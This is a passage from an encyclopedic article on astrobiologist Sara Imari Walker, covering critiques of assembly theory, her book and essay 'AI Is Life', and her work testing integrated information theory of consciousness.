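The mineralogist Robert Hazen and colleagues challenged the threshold in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions* (2024) by calculating the index for molecule-like clusters that form in water before some minerals crystallise. The values ranged from 2 for carbonic acid to 21 for the most complex clusters in two rare minerals, ewingite and ilmajokite. Hazen's team concluded that an index of 15 or more is not an unambiguous sign of life.

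Walker and others have replied that the threshold was never meant for minerals. As Siebert and colleagues summarise the reply, the figure of 15 came from fragmenting organic molecules known to be present in many copies. Crystallography averages over a whole crystal, so nobody can measure the index or the copy number of a single unit cell, the block that repeats to form the crystal. Each kind of material needs its own measurements and may have its own threshold.

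The reply is fair for unit cells, but Hazen's examples include clusters that form in solution and behave much like molecules. The reply also narrows the group's 2021 claim, in which Marshall and colleagues wrote that all molecules with a high index come from life or technology, and that the test would work whatever elements living things were made of. A threshold of 15 is no longer enough by itself to support that general claim. The threshold has not been refuted for organic molecules, since Hazen's team did not find a non-living organic mixture that exceeded it.

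Walker now treats minerals as a research problem. Real crystals have random defects, which make them more complex but exact copies rarer. She suggests that if crystals can reproduce only so much complexity, early life may have had to move from minerals to genomes made of chain molecules.

### What the 2023 paper claimed about evolution

The *Nature* paper's title describes the theory as explaining selection and evolution, and its abstract opens with the difficulty of reconciling evolution with the laws of physics. Many biologists saw no such difficulty. Johannes Jaeger's *Assembly Theory* (2024) is more sympathetic than most of the criticism, although Jaeger blames both the researchers and scientific publishing for the hype. Jaeger notes that the theory has no populations, individuals or genes and would hardly help anyone measure selective pressures in the wild. It can, however, detect that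 something has biased which objects exist. Jaeger thinks this could reveal new levels of organisation that constrain the parts below them, an idea close to the top-down causation that Walker had studied with Davies.

The text of the *Nature* paper largely supports Jaeger's reading. Sharma and colleagues state that they do not model the differences in function on which selection might act, and they present the link between A and the amount of selection as a conjecture. The title is an overstatement by the usual meaning of "explain" in biology. The group replies that it uses "selection" in a wider sense, which for Kempes and colleagues covers everything from differences in reaction rates to modern genetics. This makes the theory applicable before genes existed, when Darwinian theory is hard to apply, but it also means that evidence of selection is not necessarily evidence of evolution as biologists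 understand it.

### A general threshold

In *The Physics of Causation*, Cronin and Walker (2026) try to show that some threshold must exist for any material. Their main example is Taxol. A gram of yew bark contains about 10^16 Taxol molecules, although an estimated 10^100 molecules of comparable size or smaller are possible, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Their proof assumes that each step opens up b new possibilities and that the material spreads evenly over all of them. After d steps, a sample of N objects should then contain N/(1 + b)^(d+1) copies of each kind. This number shrinks with every step until it drops below M, the smallest number of copies an instrument can register. The highest index that anyone should detect without selection is

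a_M = ⌊ln(N/M) / ln(1 + b)⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. For a sample of 10^23 objects and an instrument that needs 10,000 copies, the limit is 62 if b is 1 and 17 if b is 10. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect a limit, but its value depends heavily on b, which varies from one material to another and which Cronin and Walker expect to rise with complexity in real chemistry. The size of the sample matters less. With b at 10, going from 10^23 objects to 10^80, about the number of atoms in the observable universe, raises the limit from 17 to 71.

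The argument depends mostly on the assumption of even spreading, but real reactions favour some products over others, with or without life. Cronin and Walker call any process that narrows a set of options to those that persist "selection", and they accept that it must have operated before biology. An abundant object above the limit would be evidence of selection in this broad sense. They go further and predict that every such object is alive or was made by something alive. That is true only if selection without life never produces abundant objects above the limit, which the theorem does not prove. Mineral clusters are an obvious place to look for an exception.

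The paper also proposes that causation is a material property and that the assembly index measures it. Most accounts of causation in science are interventional, meaning that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. Cronin and Walker instead locate causation in the object, as the minimum chain of steps that had to happen before it could exist. But the index is calculated from the object's structure, so a molecule from a tree has the same index as an identical one made in a laboratory. The index gives a lower limit on the number of steps in an object's history but can't be used to work out which steps occurred. The experiments so far support the index as a measure of molecular structure, but their results don't depend on accepting this view of causation.

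### Newer measurements

Chemists can now estimate the index in several ways. Infrared spectroscopy records how a molecule's bonds vibrate, and nuclear magnetic resonance shows how many different surroundings its carbon atoms have. The numbers of distinct vibrations and surroundings both rise with the number of distinct parts, and combining the two measurements improves the estimate. Cronin's Glasgow team, without Walker, used machine learning to infer the index from mass spectra, without needing to know the molecules' structures (Rutter, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*). The team says that careful calibration and standard instrument settings would make the predictions more reliable. This matters for space missions, where a small error near the threshold could cause a non-living sample to be mistaken for evidence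 of life.

The assembly index is also difficult to calculate. The grammar algorithms that Siebert and colleagues tested give upper and lower bounds much faster than an exact search. The researchers warn that the bounds, especially the lower ones, could put an object on the wrong side of the threshold. Masierak, who works at a Polish patent firm, has shown that the index depends on which operations are permitted. If a builder may also make a template with gaps and fill several gaps at once, the index of one 23-character string falls from 12 to at most 11. The ordinary index is thus a minimum only for a particular set of rules. Walker's information measures have a similar problem, but it is milder here because chemists can agree on one set of rules for all molecules.

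Walker's group has also begun to apply the theory to planets around other stars, where no instrument can collect a sample, by treating the atmosphere as a whole. Siebert and colleagues describe the hypothesis that the gases of an inhabited planet should take more steps to build together than those of a comparable lifeless one, and should share more of their parts. The work starts from idealised, simulated infrared spectra of gas mixtures. Atmospheric gases are mostly small molecules with low indices, so the threshold of 15 doesn't help, and any sign of life would have to come from how the gases are related to one another.

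## Her book and essays on life, technology and AI

Walker presented her ideas to general readers in *Life as No One Knows It: The Physics of Life's Emergence*, which Riverhead published on 6 August 2024. Her contract was for a book called *The Hard Problem of Life*, a title that recalls her 2016 essay with Davies.

### The book's argument

In the book, Walker stops trying to define life and calls for a theory of it instead. American Scientist's *Some Assembly Required* (2024) compares this to gravity, which physicists explain without trying to define. Definitions of life keep failing on particular cases. A popular one, from a NASA working group, describes life as a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. By that definition, a worker bee would not be alive because it cannot reproduce, an example Publishers Weekly (2024) highlights in its review. Defining life by energy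 consumption would include fire, and defining it by self-reproduction would exclude viruses.

Walker argues that known physics cannot explain life because it gives no causal role to information or selection. She offers assembly theory, the subject of the book's longest chapter, as the missing physics. One of her examples is what she calls anti-accretion, the reverse of the clumping of matter that forms planets. A meteor strike can throw matter back into space by accident, but people can launch a satellite whenever they choose because they have acquired the knowledge to do it.

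The last third of the book is partly about finding life, which Walker expects to come more from the laboratory than from telescopes. She told The New York Times (2024) that she thought alien life would turn up "in the lab first". In the book she imagines expanding Cronin's robotic experiments to the scale of the Large Hadron Collider in the hope of creating new life. American Scientist's reviewer points out that anyone who succeeded would still have to show that the product was alive, the same problem astronomers face.

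### "Life" and "alive"

In *AI Is Life*, a 2023 essay for *Noema*, the Berggruen Institute's magazine, Walker distinguishes "life" from "alive". She uses "life" for every object that can arise only through evolution and selection, and "alive" for anything carrying out those processes now. A dead cat belongs to life, since only evolution and selection could have produced it, but it is not alive.

She also treats being alive as a matter of degree. In August 2025 she told Spencer Bailey, in *Sara Imari Walker on Making Sense of Life, the Universe, and Ourselves*, that a chain of objects making other objects becomes more alive as it gets deeper. This fits the earlier distinction only if the chain is still producing objects, because a dead cat has as long a history as a living one.

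One of Walker's objections to the NASA definition of life is that only populations evolve, not individuals. The objection also applies to her own definition, because if being alive means carrying out evolution, a single cat does not qualify either. She answers that "we are lineages, not individuals". In remarks collected on the website organism.earth, she has suggested that societies may be more alive than their members because they come closer to sustaining themselves. Her position is consistent, but it gives up the everyday meaning of "alive", which applies primarily to individual organisms.

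### How reviewers received the book

Most reviews were favourable. Publishers Weekly thought the book could be "a game changer", but its review said that Walker counts anything needing 15 or more steps as living. This description blurs her distinction between living things and the products of life. A molecule of ATP needs more than 15 steps and is a product of life, but nobody would call it alive. Kirkus Reviews placed the book in the small genre that began with Erwin Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* in 1944 and found it "ingenious, but not for the faint of heart". American Scientist's reviewer, an astrobiologist, most admired how Walker connected the field with philosophy of mind and the foundations of computer science.

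The evolutionary theorist C. Brandon Ogbunu (2024), in *Where do we search for the fundamental stuff of life?*, reviewed Walker's book together with *The Catalyst*, the Nobel laureate Thomas Cech's book on RNA. Cech worries that origin-of-life research sometimes verges on hype, while Walker, in Ogbunu's words, "thrives in the speculative space". Ogbunu welcomed her willingness to try theories that look nothing like the old ones. He and Walker are both external professors at the Santa Fe Institute.

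The most hostile review, *Book Review of “Life as no one knows it”* (Zenil, 2025), came from Hector Zenil, a critic of assembly theory. He had hoped to read about Walker's own work on algorithmic probability and open-ended evolution, and complains that she instead spends much of the book promoting Cronin's theory without acknowledging its critics. His claim that several research groups have disproved the theory goes further than the evidence, and he mistakenly describes the assembly index as a count of copies rather than steps.

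His complaint about the missing critics is harder to dismiss. American Scientist's detailed summary of the book mentions disagreement over what life is but none over assembly theory. Timing may partly explain the omission, since the *Nature* paper that provoked much of the criticism appeared in late 2023 and reviewers had the book by May 2024. Still, a general reader who learned about the theory only from the book could easily think it was more settled than it was.

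### The argument of "AI Is Life"

In the *Noema* essay Walker extends her account of life to technology. Her argument has four steps:

1. Complex objects appear only at the end of a long lineage of evolution and selection.
2. Technologies are complex objects of this kind, and their lineages run through humans back to the origin of life.
3. Anything that only such a lineage can produce is part of life.
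4. AI systems are technologies, so they are part of life.

The claim about complex objects is partly empirical, and it seems safe for familiar cases. A microscope needs ground lenses and someone who knows how to arrange them, a virus needs cells to copy it, and a language model needs a vast amount of human writing. No known lifeless process makes any of the three. However, the experiments behind assembly theory tested molecules and did not establish a threshold for instruments or software. Walker relies on intuition for these. She told Bailey that if someone found an iPhone on Mars, nobody would think the planet's geochemistry had produced it.

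Walker uses "lineage" for everything that had to exist before a thing could, so in her sense technologies have lineages. Satellites, for example, depended on Newton's law of gravitation, which depended on geometry and timekeeping, which depended on organisms capable of abstract thought. This meaning is broader than descent by copying, the kind of lineage that viruses and organisms have. A microscope has no parent in the narrower sense, because people copy the design and build each instrument afresh. Language models are somewhere in between, since developers carry over the methods, and sometimes the trained parameters, of earlier models.

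Walker anticipates the objection that engineers choose what to build, whereas ravens did not choose to evolve wings. She answers that both processes work by selection and that human selection is only more directed. Her answer addresses intention but not inheritance. A raven passes on its genes when it reproduces, while a microscope helps produce the next one only if a person uses or copies it.

Counting the products of a lineage as life is a matter of definition. Under that definition, the microscope, the virus and the language model are all life, so the conclusion about AI follows directly. None of them has to be alive to count as life. A virus is arguably alive while it multiplies inside a cell. A language model with fixed parameters does not evolve by itself, although the larger system of people, companies and computers that produces new models does.

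The conclusion is therefore much weaker than the title suggests. Walker's definition covers pencils as well as AI, so meeting it does not imply that something is conscious, is an organism or has interests. She told Bailey that she did not mean the phrase in the usual sense: "I don't think we're building human-like intelligences."

### Is the definition too broad?

The essay seems to have drawn no detailed published rebuttal, but its breadth is a serious problem. A category that includes ravens, nests, pencils and satellites does not help biologists understand how a raven differs from its nest. Walker also broadens "technology" to include wings, photosynthesis and the ribosome.

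Walker defends the breadth of her definition of life by comparing it to the study of motion. Physicists made progress when they ignored the colour and texture of moving things and found that the same laws governed the moon and a falling object. A theory of life may likewise have to ignore differences that seem important now. But Newton's unification was valuable because it predicted how things move, and the essay contains no comparable prediction about technology. Walker does still distinguish organisms from tools, such as a raven from a pencil, but she does so through a separate definition of "alive", which she explains less fully than "life".

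Other writers have reached similar-sounding conclusions for different reasons. William Haseltine's *A New Form Of Life* (2026), also in *Noema*, maintains that AI is alive by any working definition drawn from biology, which is a stronger claim than Walker's. *Will AI Be Alive?*, in *The New Atlantis*, describes artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI that could pursue goals across a wide range of tasks) as a partial form of life because it would act on its own. A test based on agency would exclude pencils and microscopes. It also gives a reason, which Walker's test does not, to ask how people should treat such a machine.

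### Intelligence on a planetary scale

Walker is more interested in what technology does to a planet than in any single machine. In *Intelligence as a Planetary Scale Process* (2022), the astrophysicist Adam Frank, the planetary scientist David Grinspoon and Walker describe intelligence as something a whole planet could have. They mean collective knowledge that is acquired and applied across the globe and has become part of how the planet's systems work. They say the Earth has an "immature technosphere" by this standard, because human technology alters the climate and the oceans but not in ways that keep the planet habitable for the civilisation that depends on it.

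In "AI Is Life", Walker proposes that AI may be part of the next major transition in evolution, in which a biosphere becomes a technosphere. The biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith had linked the major transitions, such as the origin of multicellular organisms and of human language, to new ways of storing and passing on information. Her examples of this shift to a technosphere include language models, because training them requires text from all over the world, and global monitoring of the planet's health, provided that people can use the data to respond.

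The comparison with earlier transitions is loose. When cells joined into bodies, those bodies competed with one another, so selection could favour the combinations that worked. The Earth, however, has no offspring and no known competitors. Walker concedes that biological modes of evolution do not apply to whole biospheres and that scientists do not yet fully understand what evolution does at that scale. Until they do, her account of AI as a planetary transition is an analogy, though it draws attention to effects that studying individual AI systems would miss.

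### Can anyone test a theory of consciousness?

Calling AI part of life leaves open whether a machine could be conscious. In papers with Jake Hanson, a researcher in her group, Walker has approached consciousness mainly by asking what a scientific theory of it would have to look like. They focused on integrated information theory, which assigns a physical system a number, Φ, for how conscious it is. The theory starts from the observation that experience feels unified. Its proponents think this requires feedback between a system's parts, so according to the theory, a system whose signals travel in only one direction has a Φ of 0 and no experience.

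In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, Hanson and Walker (2019) showed that two circuits with the same number of parts can perform the same computation but have different values of Φ. A philosophical zombie is an imagined being that behaves like a conscious one but feels nothing.

Their most concrete example, from Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, is an electronic tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. The circuit must pass through eight internal states, A to H, which three bits are enough to represent. The designer is free to decide which pattern of bits stands for which state:

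| Circuit | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback, Φ > 0 | 000 | 110 | 010 | 101 | 111 | 011 | 001 | 100 |
| Without feedback, Φ = 0 | 000 | 100 | 010 | 110 | 001 | 101 | 011 | 111 |

Hanson and Walker chose the labels in the upper row at random, apart from A, and the resulting circuit needs signals to run back and forth between its bits. The labels in the lower row count in binary, with the ones digit on the left. The left bit flips with every coin, the middle bit flips when the left one is 1, and the right bit flips when both of the others are 1. No bit depends on one to its right, so this circuit has no feedback, but the two tollbooths look the same to a driver.

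According to the theory, one tollbooth has some experience and the other has none. To test this, a scientist must infer consciousness from something observable. If the scientist uses behaviour, they will judge both tollbooths alike, and the theory will be wrong about at least one of them. If the scientist uses the internal labels, only the theory itself connects those labels to experience, so no result could count against it. Hanson and Walker conclude that a measure of consciousness should stay the same when changes to a system's inner workings do not affect the evidence for its consciousness.

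Adrien Doerig and colleagues had already made a similar argument in 2019, but their version allowed the circuit without feedback to be larger, so a defender could reply that Φ tracked efficiency. That reply fails for the tollbooths, which use three bits each. Hanson and Walker acknowledge that it remains available for some computations, which have no equally small version without feedback.

The argument also depends on the assumption that systems which compute the same thing should count as equally conscious. Supporters of the theory reject this because they hold that physical wiring matters in itself. They could add that scientists might test the theory on people, whose reports they trust, and then extend it to machines. The tollbooth example makes that extension look doubtful but does not prove it mistaken.

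A later result is more damaging because it does not depend on this disagreement. In *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, Hanson and Walker (2023) accepted version 3.0 of the theory and found that its definition often fails to give a single value of Φ. One stage of the calculation selects the option with the lowest score, but the definition has no rule for breaking ties. A system of two logic gates has 83 equally valid values, including zero, so the theory does not determine whether the system is conscious.

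Of the ten published systems they examined, only a simple light sensor had a unique value. A 2017 paper that Walker co-wrote had reported only 0.09 for a three-part model of the yeast cell cycle, but they found 244 values between 0 and 0.83. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues published a revised version of the theory four months later in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023), so these counts apply only to the older version.

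### Talks, interviews and views on AI

Walker's ideas have reached the public largely through long interviews. Her 2024 conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast lasted more than two and a half hours and covered technology, consciousness and artificial life. She has also discussed the book with The Planetary Society's book club and appeared on The Generalist's *What Makes Something Alive?* (2025). She told Bailey, who recorded their interview during an arts festival in Aspen, that talking to people outside science was part of how she worked on the question of what life is. Since the *Nature* paper, people have written to her about applying assembly theory to music, architecture and the history of locks.

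Walker made her clearest recent remarks on AI in the Aspen interview of 1 August 2025. She thought that language models could confuse people into "thinking that they have properties they don't", though she did not say whether she meant consciousness. She said that even "supposedly superintelligent machines" could not know everything. She expected that a brain built from chemicals would be much more capable than present systems if it could be taught the algorithms now used on computers. She objected to talk of the future as inevitable, and hoped that people would "make good choices about what future they want".

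She did not say what those choices about AI should be. Walker does not appear to have taken a public position in 2025 or 2026 on AI regulation, the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI, or whether any existing system is conscious.
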